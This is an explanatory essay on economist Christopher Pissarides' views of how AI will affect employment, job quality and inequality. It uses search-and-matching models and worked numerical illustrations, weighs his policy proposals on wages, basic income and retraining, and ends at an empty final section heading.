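# Christopher Pissarides on AI, mass unemployment and policy

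## Who Pissarides is and how he explains unemployment

Christopher Pissarides is a British and Cypriot economist who studies unemployment and how technology changes work. He is Regius Professor of Economics at the London School of Economics (LSE). In 2010 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Peter Diamond and Dale Mortensen for a theory of why job seekers and employers with vacancies take time to find each other. He co-founded the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, and was its co-chair in January 2025, when it published *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing*, a three-year study of automation in the UK. The institute's *About us* page now lists him only as co-founder.

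Pissarides argues that AI will eliminate some jobs and change many more, but will not cause mass unemployment, meaning very high and lasting joblessness. Peking University's *AI Won't Take Your Job — But It Will Change It* (2026) quotes the condition he attached in a lecture there in March 2026: "If we do it properly, there isn't going to be any mass unemployment."

The condition is easier to understand through his theory, in which unemployment depends on how quickly people move from one job to the next as well as on how many jobs there are.

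### Why vacancies and unemployed workers coexist

In the simplest economic model of a market, buyers and sellers find each other at once and the price moves until supply equals demand. A labour market that worked this way would never have unemployed workers and unfilled jobs at the same time, but real labour markets always do. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2010) opens its account of the three laureates' work with this puzzle.

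They explain unemployment by friction, which is anything that delays the meeting of workers and suitable jobs. An unemployed welder may not have heard about an opening two towns away, may be unable to move there, or may lack the particular welding skills it requires. The employer turns away applicants who don't fit and keeps looking. Economists call this search and matching theory.

In earlier search models, from around 1970, workers sampled wage offers until they found one that was high enough. Pissarides found this an unconvincing explanation of long unemployment. In his Nobel lecture, *Equilibrium in the Labor Market with Search Frictions* (2011), he describes replacing the search for a good wage with the search for a good match, in which the firm is as choosy as the worker. Some people can then be out of work at any given moment even if no worker is lazy and no employer is refusing to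 hire.

The matching function puts this into a form that economists can calculate with. It gives the number of hires in a month from two inputs, the number of unemployed people (U) and the number of vacancies (V). More of either produces more hires, and doubling both doubles hires. Pissarides calls the function a "black box", since it captures the combined effect of all the frictions without describing any of them. One simple version is

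hires = A × √(U × V)

where A measures how efficiently the market brings people and jobs together. Dividing hires by U gives the share of unemployed people who find work in a month, the job-finding rate f:

f = A × √(V / U)

Suppose there is one vacancy for each unemployed person and A is 0.285, so f is 28.5% a month. Two different changes could halve f. Vacancies per unemployed person could fall to a quarter of their old level, which would mean jobs are scarce. Or A could halve while vacancies stayed the same, which would mean the jobs exist but the unemployed can't get to them or can't do them.

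Economists try to tell the two apart with the Beveridge curve, a graph of vacancies against unemployment. When firms cut back on hiring in an ordinary recession, unemployment rises and vacancies fall. When matching gets worse, or when faster structural change makes firms shed workers at a higher rate, the whole curve shifts outward, so there is more unemployment at any given level of vacancies. Economists could in principle apply the same test to AI, although a real episode may well mix the two.

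### How flows set the unemployment rate

The unemployment rate is a stock, like the water in a bath, and it depends on two flows. A macroeconomics textbook by Mankiw and Scarth defines them in monthly terms: s is the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. (For the purposes of this argument s is the rate of job loss.)

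Call the unemployment rate u. The employed share of the labour force is then 1 − u, the monthly flow into unemployment is s × (1 − u), and the flow out is f × u. Unemployment stops changing when the two are equal:

s(1 − u) = fu

Solving for u gives

u = s / (s + f)

The figures below illustrate the formula. They are not a forecast by Pissarides or anyone else.

| Illustration | Monthly job loss (s) | Monthly job finding (f) | Unemployment (u) | Average time out of work |
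|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5% | 28.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 months |
| Job loss doubles | 3.0% | 28.5% | 9.5% | 3.5 months |
| Job finding halves | 1.5% | 14.25% | 9.5% | 7 months |

Doubling s and halving f lead to the same unemployment rate, because only the ratio between them matters, but they affect workers very differently. When job loss doubles, many more people lose their jobs, and each is unemployed for a few months. Roughly the same number lose their jobs as before if job finding halves, but they spend twice as long looking for another.

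Shimer (2012), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, found that changes in the job-finding rate, f, accounted for three-quarters of the movement in American unemployment since 1948, and changes in the rate at which people left employment accounted for the rest. This evidence comes from past booms and recessions, and a wave of automation could affect unemployment differently, but it is still a reason not to judge the outlook by layoffs alone.

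Another limitation of the formula is that it assumes a fixed labour force, in which everyone either has a job or is looking for one. People who give up looking are no longer officially counted as unemployed, so u can fall even when the number of people without work does not.

### Temporary and lasting unemployment

If job loss doubles for six months in the starting economy, where unemployment is 5%, and then returns to normal, unemployment climbs to about 9.1%. It falls back to about 5.5% six months after the surge ends, and to within 0.1 percentage points of its starting level a year after, because people who lost their jobs find new ones at the usual rate. For unemployment to stay high, the job-loss rate, s, must stay high or the job-finding rate, f, must stay low.

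This is the main difference between a painful transition and mass unemployment. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment has to show that AI would eliminate many jobs and also explain why the losses would continue at a higher rate, or why the people affected would keep having trouble finding work.

The second of these has happened before. British unemployment surged in the early 1980s under tight monetary and fiscal policy, then kept rising while vacancies stayed roughly constant. In his Nobel lecture, Pissarides attributes this to growing frictions: a mismatch between workers and jobs as the economy moved from industry to services, more generous income support for the unemployed and, very likely, the build-up of long-term unemployment itself. People who have been out of work for a year or more become discouraged and search less, which lowers f. So a temporary surge in job loss can keep unemployment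 high long afterwards if it leaves enough people out of work for long enough.

Technology is a likely cause of that kind of stranding. In a 2019 lecture in Brussels, *The Future of Work in Europe*, Pissarides cited estimates that new technologies would eliminate about 15–20% of jobs over 10 to 15 years. He pointed out that advanced economies destroy and create about that many jobs in an ordinary year. But ordinary turnover mostly moves people from shrinking firms to similar, growing firms in the same sector. A worker replaced by a machine may find no jobs left in the sector and have to start again in an unrelated one.

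Suppose technology destroys 20% of jobs in the example economy over ten years, on top of normal job loss. If the displaced workers find new jobs as fast as everyone else, unemployment settles at about 5.5% instead of 5%. If they need a year on average, it settles at about 6.8% and stays there for as long as the displacement lasts. If the same losses happen within two years and the search still takes a year on average, unemployment reaches roughly 12% before it starts to fall. These figures are illustrations, and they assume that there are new jobs for the displaced workers to find. They show how much depends on the pace of job loss, and the estimates Pissarides was using in 2019 predate today's language models.

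### Vacancies and wages

That is a large assumption, and the formula cannot be used to test it, because f is an input and depends on how many vacancies firms choose to open.

The fuller theory, which economists call the Diamond-Mortensen-Pissarides model, does include that choice. The version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010) treats a vacancy as a small investment. Keeping it open costs the firm money each month, and filling it brings a profit equal to what the worker produces minus the wage. Firms go on opening vacancies until the expected profit from one more only just covers the cost of filling it:

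y − w = (r + s) × c / q

Here y is output per worker, w the wage, r the interest rate, c the monthly cost of a vacancy and q the monthly chance of filling it. If y falls but w does not fall with it, the left-hand side shrinks. Firms then open fewer vacancies, and f falls.

A worker and a firm set the wage by bargaining over the gain from their match. The wage rises with the worker's productivity, unemployment benefits and the number of vacancies per job seeker. Pissarides adds in his Nobel lecture that what a person gets from not working, such as benefits or time at home, does not fall in a recession. Wages therefore fall less than the value of the work, and part of the adjustment comes through higher unemployment.

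The model can only partly predict AI's effect on jobs, because it takes y, the output of each worker, as an input. If AI makes each worker more productive, the basic model predicts more vacancies and lower unemployment. If benefits and hiring costs also rise along with wages, it predicts higher wages and an unchanged unemployment rate. But if AI does the work well enough that a firm gains little from adding a person, the model predicts fewer vacancies, lower wages, or both. Which of these happens depends on the technology and on demand for human work, and search theory was not built to predict either. Pissarides relies on other arguments when he says that there will be enough jobs.

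### Tasks, exposure, adoption and transitions

Those arguments, and the ones against them, involve several terms that people often confuse. Pissarides's example of the bank teller is enough to show how the terms differ.

A job is a bundle of activities, or tasks. A bank teller counts cash, checks balances, updates records, explains charges and calms customers who have been charged twice. In the Peking lecture, Pissarides described how tellers lost the task of processing cash and relationship managers took their place, whose work is to make customers feel heard.

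AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If a teller has ten tasks of equal weight and AI could help with six, exposure is 60%. This doesn't mean that 60% of tellers will lose their jobs, or even that the bank will need fewer of them, since tellers who work faster might serve more customers. Exposure also describes only the jobs that exist now. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that AI might also create new occupations, which present-day data cannot cover.

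Adoption means actually using the technology at work, and it comes in degrees. A teller who drafts letters with a chatbot has adopted AI, but a bank that rebuilds its branches around AI has adopted it much more deeply, with more consequences for jobs. The economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) that the large economic effects may appear only once individual use adds up to new business processes, which can take years and has taken decades for some technologies.

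Surveys can obscure this difference. In *Wellbeing at Work and Productivity in the Age of AI*, Pissarides (2024) reported that about 80% of employers said they were using AI, but mostly in simple applications. The institute's review found that almost 80% of the firms it surveyed had adopted new technology for physical tasks, and a very similar share had done so for cognitive tasks, but its question covered robots and other automated equipment as well as AI.

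A transition is a worker's move to a new set of tasks, with the same employer or in a new job. Pissarides thinks that moves between roles are more common than moves between jobs. A teller who retrains as a relationship manager at the same bank never enters the unemployment figures, however hard the change may be, but a teller whose branch closes does, and the job-finding rate then strongly affects how long the teller stays unemployed. The teller may not hear about a vacancy, may be unable to afford to live in the city where it is, or may lack the skills it requires. Pissarides named these frictions of information, location and skills in the Peking lecture, and he considers skills the most serious.

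## Why he expects no lasting mass unemployment

In lectures, articles and interviews since 2019, Pissarides has made about half a dozen arguments that there will be enough jobs. Some suggest there will always be work for people to do. Others, even if right, show only that the change will be slow.

### The historical record

In *Should you be concerned about automation in the workplace?* (2019), Pissarides writes that technology that replaces labour has not changed employment or unemployment rates over the long run in industrial countries. When John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930, services employed about 40% of workers in Britain and the United States, and the health and hospitality sectors were tiny. Each of those two sectors now employs more people than manufacturing. Pissarides thinks the fear of technological unemployment keeps coming back because people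 can see which jobs a new machine threatens but not the jobs that don't exist yet. In a March 2024 op-ed for Project Syndicate, he wrote that the supply of jobs "has never shrunk because of mechanization".

This is strong evidence against the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. It is less reassuring about how long the bad periods last. Pissarides's own example is the decline of coal and other British industries in the 1920s and the Depression, when workers' skills and location kept them from moving into other work. He calls it a transitional episode that eventually passed, but by his dating it lasted about a decade or more. He blames it on German and American competition, so it isn't really a case of automation.

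A bigger difficulty is that the argument extrapolates from the past. Displaced workers found new work because they could do things that the machines of the day could not. The 2019 article mentions horse breeders, who could retrain to build or repair cars. If AI can learn new tasks about as fast as people can, workers will be closer to the position of the horses, which had nothing to retrain for. Two centuries of job creation are little guide to how likely that is.

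In a 2026 lecture at the University of Cyprus, Pissarides said AI may be the hardest technology economists have ever had to analyse, because it reaches cognitive work and affects tasks in almost every profession (Politis, *AI is changing work but not as we fear*). He also told Maayan Arad in a 2023 LSE interview that AI will not repeat what electricity did. Electrification created industries that made cookers, washing machines and vacuum cleaners, and manufacturing grew from at most 20% of the labour force to 40% in about half a century. He expects the new jobs from AI to be mainly in services, so he has to argue for them separately.

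He also points to forecasts that failed. In a June article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *AI的应用步伐与工作的未来* ("The Pace of AI Adoption and the Future of Work"), Pissarides (2026) wrote that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had predicted in 2013 that automation would cause large-scale unemployment, and that this hasn't happened. This is unfair to them, because their paper, as its title indicates, is about how susceptible jobs are to computerisation, meaning what machines could do. In his 2019 Brussels lecture, Pissarides had described the result more accurately, as up to 50% of jobs "at risk". Low unemployment since 2013 is evidence against the forecast of joblessness that some people read into the paper, but it doesn't refute the paper itself.

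### People create the jobs

In the June 2026 article Pissarides objects to the usual question of whether technology creates or destroys jobs. He thinks people create jobs, using whatever technology they have, so what matters is whether they will still want to create them. His example is dog walking in the park outside his London window. Twenty years ago he saw people walking their dogs there, usually at weekends. Now professional dog walkers arrive with vans full of dogs, and a poster sets rules for them, such as a limit of five dogs at a time. He pays for a dog walker himself when his daughter goes on holiday, and knows it isn't cheap.

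These jobs exist because his neighbours have well-paid, demanding professional careers that leave them little free time. The example is less reassuring than it looks, because professional office work is heavily exposed to AI and the dog walkers would lose customers if the neighbours lost their incomes.

He made the general version of the argument in Brussels, where he said that economies "can create jobs without limit" as long as people are willing to do them. His evidence was that employment and unemployment rates are much the same across rich countries, whatever their size or natural resources. A country with twice as many workers ends up with roughly twice as many jobs. But an extra worker is also an extra customer, whereas an AI system adds to demand only through what its owner spends. Pissarides also believes humans have far more imagination than any machine, but a shortage of imagination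 may not be what limits jobs. Even if people thought of endless new services, firms would hire a person to provide them only if the person did it better or more cheaply than software, at a wage the person would accept. The argument gives good reason to reject a fixed ceiling on the number of jobs, but it doesn't establish what those jobs would pay.

### Tasks and whole jobs

Pissarides uses the example of bank tellers to argue that losing some tasks to AI does not necessarily mean losing the job. In the Peking University lecture, he also used this reasoning to explain that factories adopted robots before service firms did because assembly-line work breaks easily into separate steps. Luis Garicano, another LSE professor, makes a similar argument about what he calls "messy jobs" in Business Today's *White-collar jobs aren't going away* (2026), where he says that automating the tasks that can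 be automated falls far short of automating the job.

Suppose, though, that 100 tellers spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI takes over completely. AI does no teller's whole job, but the bank can now serve the same customers with 40 tellers. To keep all 100 busy, it would need two and a half times as much of the remaining work, either from new customers or from giving existing ones more attention. Relationship management is an attempt to give existing customers more attention, but it is unclear whether that is worth enough to a bank to keep all 100 tellers. The task argument therefore explains well why occupations survive, but it doesn't reliably predict how many people they will employ.

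His argument also depends on how much AI can do without help. Pissarides said in the Peking lecture that "AI cannot do things on its own". In Cyprus he was less categorical and described AI agents that can take on complete missions, such as organising a trip. The more connected tasks an agent can finish by itself, the less a varied job protects a worker.

A job made up mostly of one task can disappear when AI takes over that task, as in legal research. Pissarides wrote in 2019 that a search engine could easily replace a paralegal who looks for precedents, and in 2023 he told Arad that legal assistants who search archives "will be gone". By June 2026 he said that senior lawyers were already using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to do in five minutes what used to take a young lawyer hours, and were hiring fewer paralegals and junior lawyers. He presents law as the clearest example of a wider effect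 on entry-level professional jobs, which fits the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's finding in August 2026 of no widespread displacement but a growing employment gap for young workers.

Pissarides answers that young people may become engineers instead of lawyers, and he cites research from 1991 suggesting that this would be good for productivity. But in his November 2024 essay he had written that AI can do many tasks in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that "fewer STEM trained professionals will be needed". If he was right about that, those young people may struggle to find work as engineers.

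### Work that people want from people

In Brussels, Pissarides named two sectors where he expects the new jobs to be, health and care, and hospitality and entertainment. Both sell what economists call luxuries, which people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. Ageing also adds to the demand for care. He cited a projection that the number of people over 65 for every 100 of working age in the EU would rise from 31 in 2015 to 54 in 2050. Paid services also replace unpaid work at home. A subsidised childcare place can create two jobs, one for the childcare worker and one for the parent who would otherwise have stayed at home.

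He allows for machines in these sectors. He told Arad that he had seen hotel robots take the lift and deliver bottles of water, and he expects robots to clean the rooms as well. But he argues that guests want a person to welcome them and patients want a person to look after them. That preference could survive much technical progress, so I would put more weight on it than on any list of things AI can't yet do.

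The figures in the Brussels lecture allow a rough check on whether there would be enough of this work. Health and care employed about 12% of workers in France and Germany and 15–20% in the Nordic countries. If France and Germany caught up with the Nordics, the sector would employ another 3–8% of their workers. That would offset roughly a sixth to a half of the 15–20% job losses in the estimates he cited, and hospitality and other services would have to supply the rest.

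Pissarides pointed out in the 2024 essay that productivity grows slowly in personal services, so the rest of the economy has to support them financially. In Britain and much of Europe the state is a large employer in these sectors, and the number of care jobs depends on its budget as well as on how many people need care.

### Slow adoption

Much of the June 2026 article is about how long firms take to use a new technology. British factories could have run on steam in the late eighteenth century, but fewer than half did until about 1850. Thomas Edison was selling light bulbs by 1880, but Pissarides dates large-scale industrial use of electricity to Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Computers appeared in the 1950s and 1960s but weren't widely used in offices until the 1980s.

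For AI, he relies on a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By his account, Anthropic compared how people use Claude at work with estimates by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which jobs are exposed to language models, and found that use lags far behind potential. He considers this the best illustration of slow adoption he has seen. However, the study covers only one company's product, and the gap could mean that the obstacles to using AI are large or that a lot of change is still to come.

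Pissarides thinks the obstacles to adopting AI are large. Some are physical. AI still lacks applications built for particular industries and local data centres to run them. The other main obstacle is what he calls "information friction", which extends his theory of the labour market. A useful technology has to be matched with workers who could use it, much as vacancies have to be matched with job seekers. Firms put off redesigning their work because they don't know where the technology or its regulation is heading, and they could lose the market to a competitor if they guess wrong. Workers face the same problem with training, since a skill may no longer be in demand by the time they have learned it.

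Slow adoption helps workers, because the same job losses cause less unemployment when they are spread over more years. But if AI will eventually do most of what people are paid for, slow adoption only postpones the problem. Pissarides also expects firms and workers to move ahead quickly once the direction becomes clear, so friction caused by uncertainty may end suddenly.

Other economists doubt that the wait will be long. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement in July warning of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. One of its organisers, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, says in The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers "each gave societies decades to adapt", and that AI may give them only a few years. A firm can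 indeed start using a chatbot on the computers it already owns, and Prakash (2023), in *Nobel Prize-winning economist who said ChatGPT would result in a four-day workweek*, noted that ChatGPT had reduced the money and computing power companies needed to use AI. But reorganising a whole firm around the technology is slower, and the historical comparison works better there.

### Shorter hours

If AI lets people produce more in less time, they could all work less instead of some of them losing their jobs. Keynes suggested in 1930 that a 15-hour week might be enough within a century. Pissarides writes in the June 2026 article that the typical British worker put in about 53 hours a week in the 1900s and puts in 28 now, and he believes it will be 15 in another hundred years. His extrapolation is reasonable, since hours falling at the same proportional rate would reach 15 in a little under 120 years.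 But he attributes the fall to the growth of part-time work as well as to shorter full-time hours, so 28 hours isn't the length of a full-time week.

His reading of Keynes has changed. In December 2019 he listed Keynes among the economists who doubted there would be enough jobs. He now calls that a misreading and says Keynes meant that people should take more leisure once they had met their basic needs. In Brussels he had also said that Keynes overlooked luxury services. The more people want restaurants, travel and care, the more hours others have to work to provide them, which supports employment but makes a 15-hour week less likely.

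The four-day week is a more modest version of the same idea. "We could move to a four-day week easily", he said in an April 2023 interview published by Time. By December he was surer, and told Prakash that pay would not fall, because people in many professions would be able to do five days' work in four. That would require 25% more output per hour. If workers took all their productivity gains as time off rather than higher pay, they would reach that level in about 11 years with productivity growing at 2% a year, or about 22 years at 1%.

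Even then, higher productivity only makes a shorter week possible, and somebody still has to choose it. A firm whose 100 employees can do five days' work in four could give everyone a day off, dismiss 20 of them, or keep everyone on full hours and sell more.

### Doubts about productivity

In July 2026 Pissarides became much gloomier about the growth that would pay for all this. He told the Royal Economic Society conference in Newcastle that "the days of fast productivity growth are over, whatever we do". The Next Web's *AI won't restore an era of rapid growth* dates the remark to 6 July. In a Bloomberg interview published by ThePrint as *AI won't revive rapid productivity growth, Nobel economist Christopher Pissarides warns* (2026), he said that up to 40% of British jobs, such as those in nursing and hospitality, are not exposed to AI and so will get no productivity gains from it.

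The arithmetic behind this is simple. If part of the economy gains nothing, the rest has to grow faster to make up for it:

growth needed in the rest = overall growth / (1 − share that gains nothing)

If the unexposed 40% of the economy doesn't grow, the rest must grow by about 3.3% a year (2 / 0.6) for overall growth of 2%, and by 5% for overall growth of 3%. This calculation treats 40% of jobs as 40% of output, which probably overstates the problem if the unexposed jobs are lower paid than average. If they produce 30% of output, the rest needs to grow by only 2.9% for overall growth of 2%. But Pissarides expects workers to move into personal services, which would enlarge the slow-growing part of the economy. If its share of output rose to 50%, the rest would need to grow by 4% for the same overall growth.

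In April 2023 he was more hopeful, "very optimistic that we could increase productivity". The change wasn't sudden, since he already doubted in the November 2024 essay that AI would make much difference to the productivity statistics. The earlier optimism is partly compatible with his later doubts, because a four-day week in some professions requires a one-off gain, which can happen even if growth across the economy is slow. He also thinks that AI will improve the quality and speed of services in ways that national statistics miss. His Cyprus lecture is harder to reconcile with the July remarks, because in the lecture he expected large productivity gains once businesses had reorganised, as with earlier technologies. Overall, he seems to expect smaller gains from AI than he once did.

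Slow productivity growth would be somewhat reassuring about jobs. If firms were producing the same output with far fewer people, output per worker would jump, unless the people they let go moved straight into much less productive work. But slow growth weakens two of Pissarides's other arguments. Demand for luxury services rises with income, as does the amount of leisure people can afford, so he can't expect AI to add little to growth and also make society rich enough for shorter hours and plentiful service jobs.

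### How his forecast has changed

In December 2019 Pissarides called the answer to whether there would be enough jobs "unequivocal". In 2023 he imagined a young worker who feared being left jobless because machines did all the work, and told Arad, "That will never happen." The 2024 essay was slightly more cautious, calling an economy-wide shortage of jobs unlikely. In *Labour markets and the future of work*, Pissarides (2025) argued that new technologies do not threaten the end of work but will require many workers to change what they do. In March 2026 he added the condition "If we do it properly", and in June he acknowledged that law firms are hiring fewer beginners.

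He had attached conditions before. In Brussels in 2019 he warned that a market left to itself might leave some people behind and make the transition slower and more painful than necessary. Those conditions were about how painful the transition would be, while the one in March 2026 was about mass unemployment itself. But one phrase from a lecture is limited evidence that his view changed, especially as he is again confident in the June article that people who want to create jobs will be able to think of them. His July 2026 remarks, apparently his latest on the subject, are about productivity and don't revise his employment forecast.

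## Job quality, inequality and the policies he proposes

Pissarides worries more about the quality and pay of the jobs AI will leave than about their number. Much of his evidence on working conditions comes from the Pissarides Review. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, funded the review, and the Institute for the Future of Work ran it with the LSE, Imperial College London, Warwick Business School and University College London.

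The Review is the work of a team, not a statement of his personal opinions. He was one of its 14 researchers, and he chaired a steering group with members from the Trades Union Congress, the Bank of England and the Institute of Directors, among others. Introducing the findings in the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Final Report of the Pissarides Review* (2025), he credits Anna Thomas, a former employment barrister who co-founded the institute with him, with leading the chapter on their implications.

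### What employers ask for

In his November 2024 essay, Pissarides described a comparison of British online job adverts from 2016 and 2022. The researchers had about 1.5 million usable adverts a year and sorted them by some 3,700 skills. Soft skills, such as communicating clearly and dealing confidently with customers, appeared in 80% of adverts, and IT skills in 40%. The three most wanted skills were the same in both years. IT changed the most, gaining and losing more skills than any other area.

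Pissarides concludes that most people will need soft skills more than advanced technical ones. The adverts are only moderate evidence for this. Employers can easily ask for a good communicator, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how scarce such people are or whether firms pay more for them. Britain also had a severe labour shortage in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so the comparison shows what employers asked for before generative AI could have had much effect.

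### What workers say about their jobs

The Review also surveyed about 5,000 workers on how technology had changed their jobs. Nearly half reported more freedom to choose where they worked, according to the Institute for the Future of Work, but over 40% reported more surveillance. Many also reported more tasks and more repetitive work.

The researchers then examined how workers' quality of life varied with the technology they used. They measured mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. People who often used everyday digital tools, such as laptops, smartphones and messaging, tended to have higher scores. Frequent users of AI, robots and wearable devices mostly had lower scores, and the difference was clearest among women aged 35 to 49.

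Just over a fifth of workers used AI frequently, and those who did reported more influence over decisions, better career prospects, more chances to use their own ideas and higher pay. They also thought they were more likely to lose their jobs, and the researchers suggest that this fear may outweigh the improvements. In his 2024 essay, Pissarides summarised the institute's research more negatively than the AI users had described their own work, saying that many applications of AI in Britain had reduced the quality of work as workers perceived it.

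His summary fits wearables better. Workers who used them reported higher pay and fairer evaluations, but also heavier workloads, more repetition and a feeling of being constantly monitored. One sales representative with a tracker in his van told a focus group that it was "like they could see me going to McDonald's". He got used to it, but he still felt pressure to account for his time.

None of this establishes that the technology caused the differences. Professionals and managers use laptops more than most workers do, and they may have had better health and more control over their day to begin with. A warehouse worker who wears a tracking device may have had a hard job before the device was introduced. To isolate the technology's effect, researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after the change and compare them with similar workers whose jobs stayed the same. Self-reports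 also miss monitoring that workers don't notice. But they are good evidence of how workers feel, and fear of losing a job does harm even if the job survives.

### Whether AI makes societies more unequal

In December 2019, Pissarides treated inequality as partly a political choice and said that the outcome to avoid was poverty wages. He thought a society might reasonably accept some people becoming very rich, as long as the lowest wages were enough to live on.

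By 2023 Pissarides was more pessimistic and told Arad that "AI will not help us have a more equal society". In the 1980s, computers had hollowed out the middle of the labour market by eliminating clerical jobs that young people used as stepping stones. The fear now was that AI would take jobs nearer the bottom, while the gains went to the highest earners, as they had in the United States.

The following March, Zheng and Li (2024, *Christopher Pissarides*) asked him whether AI would harden class divisions. He wasn't worried, and said that if it happened it would be "the fault of people". In the same interview he thought AI would probably widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries develop the technology to suit themselves. In his 2026 Cyprus lecture, however, he saw AI as a possible equaliser. According to Politis, he reasoned that many AI tools are cheap and easy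 to use, so they can help people and countries with few resources if they have the necessary education and digital infrastructure.

The 2019 and 2024 answers are compatible, since in both he said the outcome depends on political and business decisions. The 2023 and 2026 answers are harder to reconcile, though new evidence may explain part of the change. In the 2024 essay he cited research by Lindsey Raymond, Erik Brynjolfsson and Danielle Li, who found that generative AI helps less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. He suggested that this is because the AI is still learning from the highly skilled.

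Such levelling within a job doesn't necessarily make the whole economy more equal. Suppose a new call-centre worker handles 10 queries an hour and an experienced one handles 20, and AI raises these figures to 16 and 21. If pay follows output, the new worker's pay moves closer to the experienced worker's. But the firm might decide experience is no longer worth paying for and cut the experienced worker's wage. Pay within the call centre would then be more equal, but most of the gain would go to shareholders or customers.

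In 2019 Pissarides pointed out that a very large employer may face little local competition for workers and can choose to keep wages low. Its employees have much less choice over their pay, which is a reason for the government to step in.

### Wages, benefits and public services

In 2019 he proposed tackling low pay with a mandatory minimum wage or a tax incentive for employers to raise wages. In *Ideas for change*, Pissarides (2012) had suggested raising the income at which people start to pay tax, though this does not help those who already earn too little to pay it.

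The choice between a minimum wage and a tax inducement matters more if AI reduces the value of some work. Suppose a worker adds £2,400 a month to a firm's output and earns £1,900, which leaves £500 towards the cost of hiring. A minimum wage of £2,100 still leaves the firm £300 a month, so it may well keep hiring. If AI cuts what the worker adds to £2,150, only £50 is left and the firm will probably open fewer vacancies. A minimum wage therefore works well where employers underpay because they can, but less well where the work has lost value. A tax inducement protects the vacancy in both cases, but taxpayers pay for it.

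He told Zheng and Li that the government's main role for people between jobs is to provide social support, so that they have time to learn new skills and find work that suits them. This seems to conflict with his Nobel lecture, which listed more generous benefits among the causes of high British unemployment in the 1980s. Both can be right, because a longer search raises unemployment but may also lead to a better match. He has worried about the effect on unemployment when discussing basic income.

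At Davos in January 2016 he said that he was "very much in favour" of a universal minimum income, as long as it preserved the incentive to work in low-paid jobs (BIEN's *Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel economist, argues for UBI at a debate* (2016) has the transcript). During the pandemic Pissarides and Thomas (2020), in *Universal Basic Income is Entering the Mainstream*, backed a form of basic income and asked the British government to cost several versions. They suggested that a person on average income would pay extra tax equal to the payment. If the extra tax is proportional to income, each person's net gain is

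net gain = basic income × (1 − own income / average income)

With a basic income of £5,000 and an average income of £30,000, someone with no other income gains £5,000, someone on £15,000 gains £2,500, and someone on £60,000 loses £5,000. Everyone also keeps about 17p less of each extra pound they earn, which brings back the problem of incentives. Pissarides and Thomas called that objection "academic" and cited a Finnish pilot in which a basic income had not put people off working. But a pilot tests the whole policy only if it also raises the participants' taxes.

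His support for a basic income may have weakened since. In an undated McKinsey Global Institute interview, *How can we make labor shifts work for people?*, he recalled expressing "some support" for the idea because it would cover part-time and gig workers, but added that many issues remained. His 2024 essay doesn't propose it. He doesn't seem to have taken a public position on taxing robots.

He is much firmer about public services. In 2023 he told Arad that it was "complete nonsense" for a government to say it couldn't afford to compensate low-paid health and education workers for inflation, and he worried that they would leave. Public-sector pay also matters for employment, because he expects care to provide many of the new jobs, and people displaced from offices will not move into care work in large numbers if it pays badly. But the money has to come from taxes, and his doubts about productivity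 growth make it harder to see where the extra revenue would come from.

Pissarides (2025) makes his broadest comparison of policies in *Automation Technologies and Jobs*, slides for a January 2025 webinar at the International Monetary Fund. He contrasts the Scandinavian countries, which help workers through safety nets, universal access to education and stable economic policies, with the United States and China, which put entrepreneurship, research and new technology first. He thinks the American approach does better on productivity and the European one on wellbeing, and that Singapore successfully combines the two. The comparison is a useful reminder that governments have a choice, but it doesn't show which policy produced which result. Singapore is a city-state with no distant regions whose workers need to retrain or relocate, so larger countries may find its combination difficult to copy.

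### Whether retraining works

Training appears in almost all his proposals. He wants governments to subsidise it, especially for small firms, and to run programmes for people over 50, who find it hardest to start again. He mentions two European approaches, Scandinavia's subsidised training between jobs and Germany's apprenticeships in place of higher education. For employers, he cites a McKinsey finding that American companies benefited from giving each employee at least 75 hours of training a year. That is about two working weeks, and companies that can spare the time may be doing well for other reasons.

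There is a good economic argument for the subsidy. Without it, firms will provide too little training, because a firm that pays for training loses its investment if the worker leaves for a competitor. Small firms also have fewer people to cover for someone on a course.

According to the IMF slides, government-sponsored programmes "have proved successful in Europe", but the broader evidence is more mixed. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people, including training, job-search help and subsidised jobs. The average effect was close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after the programme ended. Gains were larger for programmes that built skills and for the long-term unemployed, the group that most concerns Pissarides. He therefore has reason to favour training, but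 it works slowly, and most past programmes did not teach skills that AI might take over before the course ended.

In the earlier example of technology destroying 20% of jobs over ten years, unemployment settled at about 6.8% when displaced workers needed a year to find new ones. If they all instead took a six-month course that worked perfectly, and then found jobs as fast as anyone else, unemployment would still settle at about 6.4%, counting the trainees as unemployed. With a three-month course, it would be about 6.0%. Workers who retrain before they lose their jobs can avoid unemployment altogether, so training by employers is the most promising part of his plan.

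Training also does not solve a lack of suitable local jobs. When the Review's researchers asked workers what would make it hard to change roles or employers, the main obstacle was geography. Fewer than half agreed that it was easy to find suitable jobs locally. Pissarides ranks skills above location, and he may be right, since people notice a lack of local vacancies more easily than gaps in their own abilities. But a retrained worker in a town with no vacancies still needs affordable housing elsewhere, good transport or a job that can be done from home. The Review therefore puts more emphasis on place than he usually does, and calls for much more investment in skills and connectivity in weaker regions.

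### Advice to employers and students

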